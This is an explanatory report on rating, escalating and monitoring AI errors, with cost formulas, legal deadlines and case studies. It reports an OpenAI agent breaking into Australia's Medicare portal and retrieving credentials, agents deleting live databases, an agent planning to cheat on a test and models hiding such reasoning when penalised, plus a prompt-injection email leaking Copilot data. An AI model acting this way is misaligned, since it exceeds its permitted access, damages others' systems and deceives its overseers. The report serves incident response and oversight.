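A broad floor can create too many emergencies. If a bank's chatbot gives 2,000 answers a day and 0.1% are false, confirming every false answer would create two Sev-1 incidents a day, each serious enough to involve the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Staff might soon avoid confirming false answers. The bank could avoid much of this by limiting the floor to false statements that customers could act on, such as an incorrect rate, fee or deadline.

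While the number of people affected is unknown, it is safer to start at the tier that fits the blast radius than to start low, because a low-tier incident has fewer people looking for the evidence that would raise its tier.

The team also needs a written rule for lowering the tier, or the decision may depend on how hard the tool's owner argues. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative scale for security flaws, lets staff lower a critical flaw that exists only in server products to "important" if exploiting it requires a user to do something.

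For an AI error, the rule could require staff to check a sample of past conversations. Suppose the shop finds one wrong refund answer, and staff then read a random 300 of the previous three weeks' 8,400 conversations and find no others. If 1% of the conversations contained the error, a random sample of 300 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%. That could still mean nearly 84 misled customers. The shop can reasonably choose a tier meant for a few dozen people, but it can't conclude that only one customer received the wrong answer.

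Fixing the assistant makes the incident less urgent but should not lower the tier by itself, because some customers may already have acted on the answer. Similarly, complete access records would have been a better reason for Meta to downgrade its incident than the end of the exposure was.

Companies should keep the original tier on record after a downgrade. Otherwise they can't tell whether their first ratings are usually too high or too low.

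### The same four incidents under two rubrics

The order of the questions can change the tier, even when nobody disputes the facts. Two simple rubrics, both running from SEV 1 to SEV 4, illustrate this.

With a customer-first rubric, staff start by asking whether customers received the AI's output without an employee checking it. If so, the incident is SEV 1 if it caused widespread serious harm, SEV 2 if it caused a smaller financial loss, and SEV 3 otherwise. If not, it is SEV 3 if it disrupted a service or created a security problem, and SEV 4 otherwise.

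With an impact-first rubric, staff first ask what the error affected, regardless of its audience. The incident is SEV 1 if a core service failed completely or sensitive data was exposed to unauthorised people. It is SEV 2 if a core service worked badly, SEV 3 for a limited financial loss or the failure of a minor service, and SEV 4 for anything less.

The ratings below are illustrative. None of the companies used these rubrics.

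| Incident | Customer-first | Impact-first | Facts that decide the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | SEV 2 | SEV 3 | A customer relied on the chatbot; his known loss was C$650.88 |
| Meta | SEV 3 | SEV 1 | Only staff saw the advice; it led to the exposure of sensitive data |
| Amazon retail, 2 March | SEV 3 | SEV 2 | The AI advised an engineer; shoppers saw wrong delivery times |
| AWS Cost Explorer | SEV 3 | SEV 3 | Customers never saw Kiro's output; a minor service stopped in one region |

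The ratings differ most for Meta. Under the customer-first rubric, exposing user data gets the same tier as losing a spending chart. On a scale like Atlassian's, staff would handle a SEV 3 during working hours, but Meta's exposure lasted only about two hours. Meta's own rating was closer to the impact-first rating.

The Amazon rating depends on how staff interpret the customer-first question. Shoppers didn't see the AI's advice, but they saw the wrong delivery times that probably resulted from it. If staff ask whether customers felt the effects of the error, both the Amazon and AWS incidents could be rated more severe. The Meta incident would still be SEV 3, because users noticed nothing.

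Air Canada is the only case with a worse rating under the customer-first rubric than under the impact-first one. The impact-first rating of SEV 3 could be too low, since nobody has published how many other passengers received the same answer. If the airline had started with a high rating because it did not know the scope, the incident would have been SEV 1 under the customer-first rubric until staff searched the chatbot's conversations. Leung's floor would also make it Sev-1 if an airline's fare rules count as a regulated context, which a company using the floor would have to decide in advance.

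tianpan.co comes close to a customer-first rubric, since it treats internal-only failures as useful warnings but not as incidents in the traditional sense. This may not extend to an employee who acts on wrong advice, because its examples are technical measures, such as a fall in search precision from 0.94 to 0.88. The post also calls the Air Canada error "reversible" because the damage stops once the company fixes the chatbot. That is a generous use of the word, since fixing the chatbot would not have refunded Moffatt's tickets.

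A rubric that considers impact first seems the better default because it separates the Meta incident from the much milder AWS one. It can then set a minimum tier for errors that reach customers. A company that starts by asking whether an error reached customers is likely to underrate internal errors before examining their effects.

### How researchers score severity

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 AI models on two sets of tasks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o then read the records and scored each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers grouped these scores into three weights.

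| Judge's score | Judge's label | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Informational | Minor issue, or no real error | None |
| 1.5–3 | Low | Wrong output, recoverable problem | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Repeated failures | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | Exposed personal data, security problem | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | Destructive operation, data loss | 1 |

The researchers call their three weights low, medium and high, so an error that the judge labels "high" counts as medium in their results. In the finding that most violations were low or moderate, "moderate" can include exposing someone's personal data.

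If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The researchers then calculate risk as follows:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations

Under this formula, destroying a database counts the same as four wrong outputs in separate tasks. Suppose one agent commits minor violations in 14 out of 100 tasks. Its risk is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035. Another commits violations in 10 of the 100 tasks, of which eight are minor, one exposes personal data and one destroys data. The average weight is 0.35, so its risk is also 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035. A company would be unwise to treat these agents as equally safe.

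Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also based on an average, so it can hide them too, though to a lesser extent.

The newest models committed fewer violations, and severe violations were rare. In the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. For a shop, these results are more encouraging about deletions and data leaks than about payments.

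The researchers acknowledge that using a language model as a judge raises reliability concerns, and they leave human validation to future work. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models scored by the same judge than for deciding whether a real incident is SEV 1 or SEV 2. They also come from simulations, so they measure how bad an error would probably have been.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports to compile 487 records of incidents, security flaws and demonstrations involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second checked them all. Because the second person could see the first's decisions, the researchers do not report how often two independent raters would agree.

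The registry records whether harm was realised, meaning a real party suffered a consequence, or only demonstrated. It has no severity score. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database counts as realised. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but this counts as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
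|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 records (38%) involve realised harm. That percentage depends mostly on the mix of sources, so adding a hundred more research demonstrations would lower it without making any agent safer.

The registry cannot show whether internal errors are less severe than customer-facing ones. It records the type of system, such as an enterprise assistant or a consumer chatbot, but its coding scheme does not separate internal from customer-facing use. It also has too little information on reversibility, authority and financial loss to analyse them. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as an incident with one victim.

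It does have a category for people acting on an AI's output, which is what happened at Meta. Of the 36 records in this category, 31 (86%) involve realised harm. Harmless bad advice rarely attracts a public report, so the 86% is not the chance that bad advice causes harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their figures as failure rates, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

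### Actual harm or potential harm

The AWS Cost Explorer incident received SEV 3 under both rubrics because the loss was small. If staff had rated it by what Kiro could have deleted, the tier might have been much higher.

Meghnagi and colleagues argue that severity should reflect both what an AI system did and what data and resources it could reach. They want investigators to find out which documents it could retrieve, which tools it could use and which other systems relied on its outputs. They are writing mainly about attacks, where an intruder may have done more than the evidence shows. The argument is weaker for an accidental error with complete logs, because staff can see what the system did.

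Actual harm is easier to count and compare than potential harm, and several official definitions depend on it. Sidhu and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act, like the OECD, defines incidents by harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Potential harm is easy to exaggerate, because almost any mistake by an agent with broad permissions might have been a disaster. A company that rated every mistake by its worst imaginable outcome would rate most of that agent's mistakes SEV 1.

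An organisation that rates only actual harm will underrate dangerous errors that happen to cause none. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the real customer, so nothing bad happens. If the airline records no incident, the agent will keep skipping the check until someone guesses a reference and gets into a stranger's account.

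The published severity ladders already include some potential harm. Bizzi's SEV2 covers the risk that a fault will spread, and Leung's covers bias that staff find before a model goes live. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk fields routinely monitor near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The registry suggests the same gap, since only five of its 92 failures without an attacker caused no realised harm. It is unlikely that nearly every mistake by an agent harms someone, so companies probably publish few of the mistakes that don't.

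A company can rate each incident for both actual and potential harm. During the incident, it should base its response on potential harm, because the final damage is not yet known. Afterwards, it should use actual harm to decide what it owes the people affected, and potential harm to decide how thoroughly to review the system and its permissions.

The potential rating needs a limit, and a reasonable one is the harm the system could have done with the access it had, without another safeguard failing. The airline agent would rate high because the identity check had already failed. A faulty draft that a reviewer caught would rate lower because the safeguard worked. Kiro's rating would depend on whether its role gave it access to customer databases as well as Cost Explorer, which Amazon could check in the role's settings.

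## Who is told, how fast, and who can stop the system

A severity tier sets how urgently staff respond to an AI error. Staff also need an escalation plan that specifies in advance who may switch the system off, when to call the lawyers and who writes to customers.

### From the first report to closure

Suppose a support employee notices that the shop's AI assistant has promised a customer 60 days to return a coat. She should be able to declare an incident herself, which formally opens it and puts the response rules into effect. If only managers can do this, her report waits until a manager reads it. If she is mistaken, the on-call engineer can check the answer against the returns policy and close the incident in ten minutes.

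If the answer is wrong, the engineer chooses a severity tier and one person takes charge. Many technology companies call this person the incident commander. The commander assigns the work, keeps a written timeline and leaves the repair to others, because an engineer busy with the repair may not notice that nobody has warned the support desk. The commander should preferably not be the assistant's owner, who has a reason to play the problem down.

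Whoever is on call should have the authority to stop the system. If the engineer needs a director's approval at 3 a.m., the assistant keeps answering until the director responds. It makes sense to require more approval for restarting the system, because by then there is time to think and a hasty restart can repeat the harm.

Legal staff should join the response as soon as the error may have harmed an outsider, exposed personal data or started a legal deadline. Communications staff need to join before the first message goes out, so that the account on the website matches the one from the support desk.

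The shop should tell customers once it knows the answer is wrong, while they can still act on it. The woman with the coat needs to know before she posts it, but she doesn't need to know why the assistant got the limit wrong. The incident can close when staff have corrected the fault, dealt with the people it affected and written down what to change.

An internal error, such as the agent wrongly changing the returns limit in the shop's policy database, follows a similar path but requires an extra decision.

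| Step | Internal: an agent changes the limit in the database | Customer-facing: the assistant states the wrong limit |
|---|---|---|
| First report | An employee sees an odd number | A customer complains, or an employee reads the chats |
| Stopping it | IT staff withdraw the agent's access | The on-call engineer switches the assistant off |
| First thing to find out | Which websites, tills and people use the limit | Which conversations contain the answer |
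| Legal and communications staff | Join if the limit has reached anyone outside | Join at once |
| Telling customers | Only if they saw or relied on the limit | As soon as the shop knows the answer is wrong |

On the internal path, a named person should check whether the effect has spread outside the organisation, and check again as new facts come in. The IT staff who fix the database may have no regular contact with the support desk and may close the incident once the number is corrected.

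### Stopping an agent before anyone knows the cause

When an agent is still acting, the damage grows with every minute engineers spend diagnosing the fault. They often prefer to diagnose first because a hasty fix can make the fault worse.

A simple rule shows how little certainty the engineer needs. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *H* the harm the agent does each hour if it is, and *C* the hourly cost of doing without the agent. Stopping it is the better choice when

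*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the shop has an agent that issues refunds, and an employee suspects that it is paying people who have returned nothing. If she is right, the shop loses £1,000 an hour. Stopping the agent and processing refunds by hand costs £60 an hour in extra work. The engineer should stop the agent if there is more than a 6% chance that the employee is right.

The threshold is much higher when switching the system off is expensive. If an agent blocks £800 of fraudulent orders an hour, the engineer would need to be 80% sure before switching it off over a suspected fault of the same size. It may be better to withdraw one permission and leave the agent running.

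Stopping an agent also takes more than closing the chat window, because the agent may have started other programs, passed part of the job to a second agent or queued refunds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what people should record about security incidents involving agents. It points out that agents can assemble tools, sub-agents and outside data as they run, in combinations that nobody tested. An engineer can revoke the agent's credentials before she knows what it has started, then halt the programs and cancel the queue.

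Some errors happen too fast for a person to stop them. The PocketOS agent destroyed a database and its backups in about nine seconds, so only an automatic stop could have helped. The shop could, for example, set its refund agent to pause after five refunds in a minute until an employee has reviewed them.

Containment can also destroy evidence. Restarting an agent may wipe its working memory, and restoring earlier instructions may overwrite the faulty ones. The engineer should save a copy first if that takes seconds, but she should not let the refunds continue for an hour to do so.

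### The records that lead back to the people affected

Once the system has stopped, the shop has to work out what the system did and to whom. It can only do this with records it was already keeping.

| Record | What the shop can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt and the instructions then in force | Whether the wrong limit came from the shop's own instructions |
| Documents the system looked up | Whether it used an outdated policy page |
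| Outputs, with times | Which conversations contain the wrong limit |
| Tool calls and their results | Which refunds an agent paid and which entries it changed |
| Recipients | Whom to contact |

An organization can easily forget to notify the people who received the erroneous output. Customers can also be hard to contact, because a chat log may identify them only by a session number.

A log of what the agent wrote may also leave out the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it does not pass on all the error messages. An investigator would need the tool's own records to find this out. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. One OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on a test. But they cite research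 in which penalising a model for such reasoning led it to hide its bad behaviour, so investigators should compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also log what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, and which other agents it delegates work to. This matters for faults that build up slowly. If a false instruction enters an agent's memory in March, it might not cause a wrong refund until October. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems (those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring) must have logs, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. The company could therefore lawfully have deleted the March entry by October. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, memory or delegation.

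Keeping all logs forever is risky because they contain customers' personal data. The experts warned that incident reports could leak such data and that attackers might target the reporting systems themselves. A company could delete the full text of conversations after some months and keep a shorter index for longer, listing the date, the recipient, the system version and any action the system took.

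### The Medicare portal

Escalation can go wrong even after a company has found the problem, as it did in Australia in 2026. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregate data.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files and statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

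Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the break-in, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, so the break-in is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal |
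| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the incident "low" and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers hear of it, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |

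OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the break-in, and then at least 29 days to tell the agency. The first delay is easier to excuse, because OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs when it found the break-in. It had begun that review after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have found the break-in.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company first "wanted to understand more of the facts". That is understandable, since a false alarm would have embarrassed OpenAI and wasted the agency's time.

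But the extra weeks did not produce a complete account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology and a fuller account of the incident. According to IT-Online's report on that account, the model had retrieved credentials. Unless OpenAI meant different things by "credentials", its first notice was wrong on a point that matters to anyone securing a server. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to call in mid-August and say that an agent had got in and that it was still finding out what the agent took.

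Early notices create a risk that others will repeat incomplete information. On 18 September, a briefing for the Australian minister repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials. Whoever sends an incomplete notice should therefore keep a list of its recipients and send all of them any correction.

#### Delays at the receiving end

OpenAI emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the reported flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived.

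The agency had some reason to check first, because anyone can write to a public inbox, and a stranger could shut down a service by email if staff acted on every warning. But OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, and staff could have called the company to confirm that the message was real. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, did not contact OpenAI until 16 September. Taking the portal offline was also a minor disruption, because its users were mostly researchers who could wait for their statistics.

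Meanwhile, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports home affairs minister Tony Burke's claim that attackers now exploit a weakness about 10 hours after somebody detects it, down from two and a half years. Attackers may take much longer to exploit an obscure statistics site, but 29 days is still a long time to leave its owner unaware.

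The "low" rating was a fair measure of actual harm, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But the rating was a poor guide to who should be told. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, planned to brief the minister's office at a "regular catchup". When the office asked on 19 September whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, he replied that he had not, because his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw.

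OpenAI's staff had made much the same mistake. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that they saw a technical situation and looked for technical contacts. People on both sides treated the incident as a server flaw, but ministers wanted to be told that an AI system had broken into a government website without anyone asking it to.

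Neither of the shop's two paths would have handled this incident well, because the agent was internal and the agency was affected as the owner of a website, not as a customer. A company whose agents can reach the internet needs a separate process for notifying outsiders who aren't customers, including a way to find the right person at an organisation it has never dealt with.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. There is some evidence of improvement. KBC reports that the company now has an alarm for agents that use the internet in unintended ways during training, and that it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

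### What the law requires

OpenAI could choose when to write because no Australian law set a deadline. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty. Four laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines or soon will, but each covers only certain companies and kinds of harm.

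| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Can an error in internal use trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | Yes, if it disrupts important services |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious |
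| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes, but only in extreme cases |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Yes, but only in extreme cases |

#### Financial firms under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer system failures whether or not AI caused them. An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of six thresholds. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss can qualify by itself. The client threshold is more than 10% of the service's users, or more than 100,000 people. The duration threshold is more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for an important service. The threshold for losses is €100,000. The other three concern reputation, lost data and effects in more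 than one EU country.

Suppose a bank's internal agent changes a setting and stops payments for three hours, at a cost of €150,000. The bank must report the incident because it exceeds the thresholds for duration and losses, even though no customer has seen anything the agent wrote. The bank must also tell its clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests.

Now suppose the bank's chatbot gives 120,000 customers the wrong interest rate. That is more than enough clients to meet DORA's reporting threshold, but DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the firm's systems. A wrong answer from a chatbot that is working normally may not count. The internal error could therefore be reportable when the customer-facing one is not.

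#### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 applies to a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The article would not cover the shop's refund assistant, because answering questions about returns is not a high-risk use. Software that ranks job applicants generally is high-risk, even though only the employer's staff see its output. If it unlawfully discriminates, its provider may have to report the incident. It is less clear whether this duty applies when an employer builds such a tool only for itself, because the article refers to systems placed on the EU market.

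The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it applies from 2 August 2026, but that the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

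Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and finish it later, the approach Kwon now recommends. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Revoking an agent's credentials from outside should be allowed, but retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears might not be.

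#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office. The first is a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and the second is a death or injury after the developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

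That last kind could happen without a victim, entirely inside a laboratory. The largest developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act was amended to bring it close to California's law and uses similar categories, but it gives developers three days to report instead of California's 15.

The Medicare break-in would probably not have required a report under any of these four laws. OpenAI is not a financial firm, its agent was not a high-risk product on the EU market, and nobody was hurt. If a report had been required, a 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both before OpenAI's email on 10 September. But apart from DORA's duty to tell clients, these laws only require telling an authority, which would still have had to pass the warning to the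 people running the server.

#### Australia's planned duty

Australia now intends to fill this gap. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour, where an AI does something its developers did not intend, as well as cyber incidents, so an error with no victim could qualify.

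Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government. Nobody has yet said how many hours or days that means, and the legislation will not reach parliament until 2027. The government has not published the review's findings, including those on the agency's own delays.

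### Escalating too much and too little

Telling everybody about everything after a case like this could backfire, as Services Australia's experience shows. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit that found the agency's privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, or about 31 a day. In 2024–25 it had 89 data breaches serious enough to require notification, roughly one for every 128 incidents. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time. The audit does not show that the volume caused the delays, but an agency in that position would struggle to handle many new AI reports.

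Too many alarms can also make people miss real ones, just as reviewers relax when most drafts are correct. Suppose a company has four serious AI errors a month. A loose rule wakes a manager 40 times, including once for each serious error, but she has grown used to false alarms and acts promptly on only half the calls. A stricter rule wakes her eight times and misses one error, but she acts promptly on every call, so she handles three of the errors promptly instead of about two. If each escalation also requires six hours of meetings and paperwork, the loose rule takes 240 hours a month and the stricter one 48.

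The harm from escalating too little is harder to see and often falls on someone else. While OpenAI checked its facts, Services Australia's server still had an open security hole. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. A company that considers only harm to itself will therefore tend to tell outsiders too late, which is the best argument for a legal deadline.

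A deadline that runs from discovery could discourage companies from looking for old incidents, which is already expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review and had informed over 100 organisations. Head Topics says companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties in Australia, which may reduce this problem there.

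A company can avoid much of the conflict between too many alarms and too few by requiring different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Stopping an agent can require very little evidence when the agent is easy to restart. Telling the owner of an affected system can require only slightly more, because a short notice marked "unconfirmed" takes up only a few minutes of one person's time. The company can require stronger evidence for waking executives and calling meetings.

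The sender also has to confirm that someone has received the notice. A simple rule is that if nobody acknowledges a warning within an hour, the sender phones, and then tries someone more senior. Under that rule, OpenAI's warning would have reached a person at Services Australia on the morning the email arrived.

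## How much monitoring each level of blast radius calls for

Escalation rules take effect only after somebody notices an error. How much an organisation should check an AI system's outputs depends mainly on how much harm a wrong output does and whether anyone can reverse it. For most systems, having people check every output would cost more than the errors do.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose an American retailer has an assistant that answers 10,000 customer questions a day. Checking one answer takes an employee a minute and costs the retailer 50 cents. The table lists the retailer's main monitoring options from lightest to heaviest.

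| Check | Cost | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the logs after a complaint | Storage, and some staff time per complaint | Repeats of an error that a customer has already noticed |
| Staff check a random sample | $50 a day for 1% of answers | Later errors from a fault that might otherwise last for weeks |
| Software checks every answer | $100 a day, if each check costs one cent | Errors of a kind that somebody has told the software to look for |
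| A person approves each answer or action first | $5,000 a day, and a wait each time | Any error the approver notices, including the first |

The $5,000 would pay for about 21 people who did nothing but read answers for eight hours a day.

Relying on complaints appears to cost almost nothing, but the retailer then learns only of the errors that customers report. If one in 500 people who receive a wrong answer complains, the retailer gives an average of 500 wrong answers by the time it receives the first complaint. The complaint may also come late, because a customer wrongly told that she has 60 days to return a coat has no reason to complain until the retailer refuses it. Asking customers for feedback may not help much. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered views from three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST.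 One participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

Automated checks can be fixed rules or "LLM judges", language models that grade another model's outputs. A rule could block any answer that gives a returns limit other than 30 days, but it would miss a wrong delivery charge. A judge is more flexible but needs something reliable to compare the answer with. If the judge and the assistant rely on the same outdated policy page, the judge will approve the wrong limit. Good reference material is also slow to write. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had spent months writing about 40 test problems with solutions, and another six months reaching roughly 100.

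Software can block a faulty answer if it checks the answer before the customer sees it. A later check can only alert staff to the fault.

### How many errors get past a random sample

Suppose staff check a random fraction *s* of outputs, and a reviewer who looks at a wrong output recognises it with probability *d*. The reviewers then catch any given wrong output with probability *s* × *d*. When a new fault starts, the chance that they first catch it at the *k*th wrong output is

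(1 − *sd*)^(*k* − 1) × *sd*

because they must miss the first *k* − 1 and then catch the next one. The average of this distribution is

mean number of wrong outputs up to the first catch = 1 / (*s* × *d*)

If staff check 1% of outputs and recognise 80% of the wrong ones they see, they catch one wrong output in 125. A fault will therefore have produced 125 wrong outputs, on average, by the time staff first catch one.

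The number of people a fault misleads before anyone catches it doesn't depend on how common the errors are. A fault that produces 500 wrong answers a day reaches 125 in six hours, while one that produces five a day takes 25 days.

Individual faults vary widely around the average. Reviewers will catch half of all such faults within 87 wrong outputs, but about one fault in 20 will produce more than 370 before they catch it.

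An 80% recognition rate is also optimistic, given how many errors doctors and programmers missed in the experiments on catch rates. If the retailer's reviewers recognise only 30% of wrong answers, the average rises from 125 to 333. People who check a small sample carefully may do better than people who have to approve every draft. The retailer can measure its reviewers' recognition rate by slipping known wrong answers into the sample and counting how many they notice.

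### The cheapest sampling rate

Checking more outputs shortens a fault but costs more in staff time. Let *N* be the number of outputs a day, *c* the cost of reviewing one, λ the average number of new faults a day, and *h* the harm from each wrong output. Then

daily cost = *csN* + λ*h* / (*sd*)

The first part is the cost of reviewing. The second is the harm, since each fault produces an average of 1/(*sd*) wrong outputs up to the first catch. Doubling *s* doubles the first part and halves the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

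*s*\* = √(λ*h* / (*cNd*))

If the result is above 1, the cheapest policy is to check everything.

Suppose the retailer's assistant develops a new fault once every 30 days, and each wrong answer costs $5 on average because one in ten misled customers makes a late return that costs the retailer $50. Suppose the retailer also has an internal agent that approves 10,000 supplier payments a day, and a wrong approval costs $500 on average. The other figures are the same for both systems, with reviews at 50 cents each and an 80% recognition rate.

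| | Customer assistant | Internal payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per wrong output | $5 | $500 |
| Cheapest sampling rate | 0.65% | 6.5% |
| Outputs checked each day | 65 | 645 |
| Average wrong outputs up to the first catch | 194 | 19 |
| Cost of reviews each day | $32 | $323 |
| Average harm each day | $32 | $323 |

A hundredfold increase in harm justifies only ten times as much sampling, because more frequent sampling already ends each fault sooner, leaving fewer errors for further checks to prevent. The internal agent still needs far more checking than the customer-facing assistant, even though no customer sees its outputs.

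The best checking rate also depends on volume. If the payments agent handled only 100 payments a day and nothing else changed, the cheapest rate would be 65%. A company-wide rule to check 5% of everything would mean checking 500 of the assistant's answers each day, more than necessary, but only five of the 100 payments. Internal tools often have fewer users than customer-facing ones, so a flat percentage can easily leave them with too few checks.

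The retailer will have to guess some of these figures, especially the harm, but a rough guess is good enough. If it underestimates *h* by a factor of four, it will sample at half the ideal rate, and its total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. On these figures, checking every output afterwards would be cheapest only if each wrong output cost at least $120,000.

### Slow responses and ordinary mistakes

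The formula counts wrong outputs only up to the first catch, but the system keeps making errors until someone stops it. Suppose a fault makes 5% of outputs wrong, or 500 a day. Reviewers catch the first wrong output after about nine hours at the 0.65% sampling rate and 56 minutes at the 6.5% rate. If staff then take four hours to confirm the fault and switch the system off, it produces about 83 more wrong outputs. For the payments agent, that is more than four times the 19 produced before detection.

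At that point the retailer gains more from stopping the agent faster than from checking more payments. Doubling the sampling rate would prevent about ten wrong payments per fault, worth $4,800, but would add $9,700 a month in review costs. Cutting the delay from four hours to one would prevent about 62 wrong payments, worth $31,000. However, organisations may not have planned how to stop an agent. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

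Staff also have to read the sample promptly. If they review Monday's outputs on Friday, the fault can produce another 2,000 errors in the meantime.

The formula also treats the first wrong output as proof of a new fault, but the assistant always makes some mistakes. Suppose 2% of its answers are normally wrong and a fault raises this to 7%. In a daily sample of 65, reviewers would find about one wrong answer on a normal day and three or four on a faulty one. If they raised the alarm at four, they would have a false alarm about once every seven weeks and miss the fault on half the days it was active. With 645 checks a day, they would find about ten wrong answers on a normal day and 36 on a faulty one, so the fault would be hard to overlook.

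Reviewers with a small sample can learn more by checking what the errors have in common. Three answers that all give the same wrong 60-day limit suggest a single cause, whereas three unrelated errors may be due to chance.

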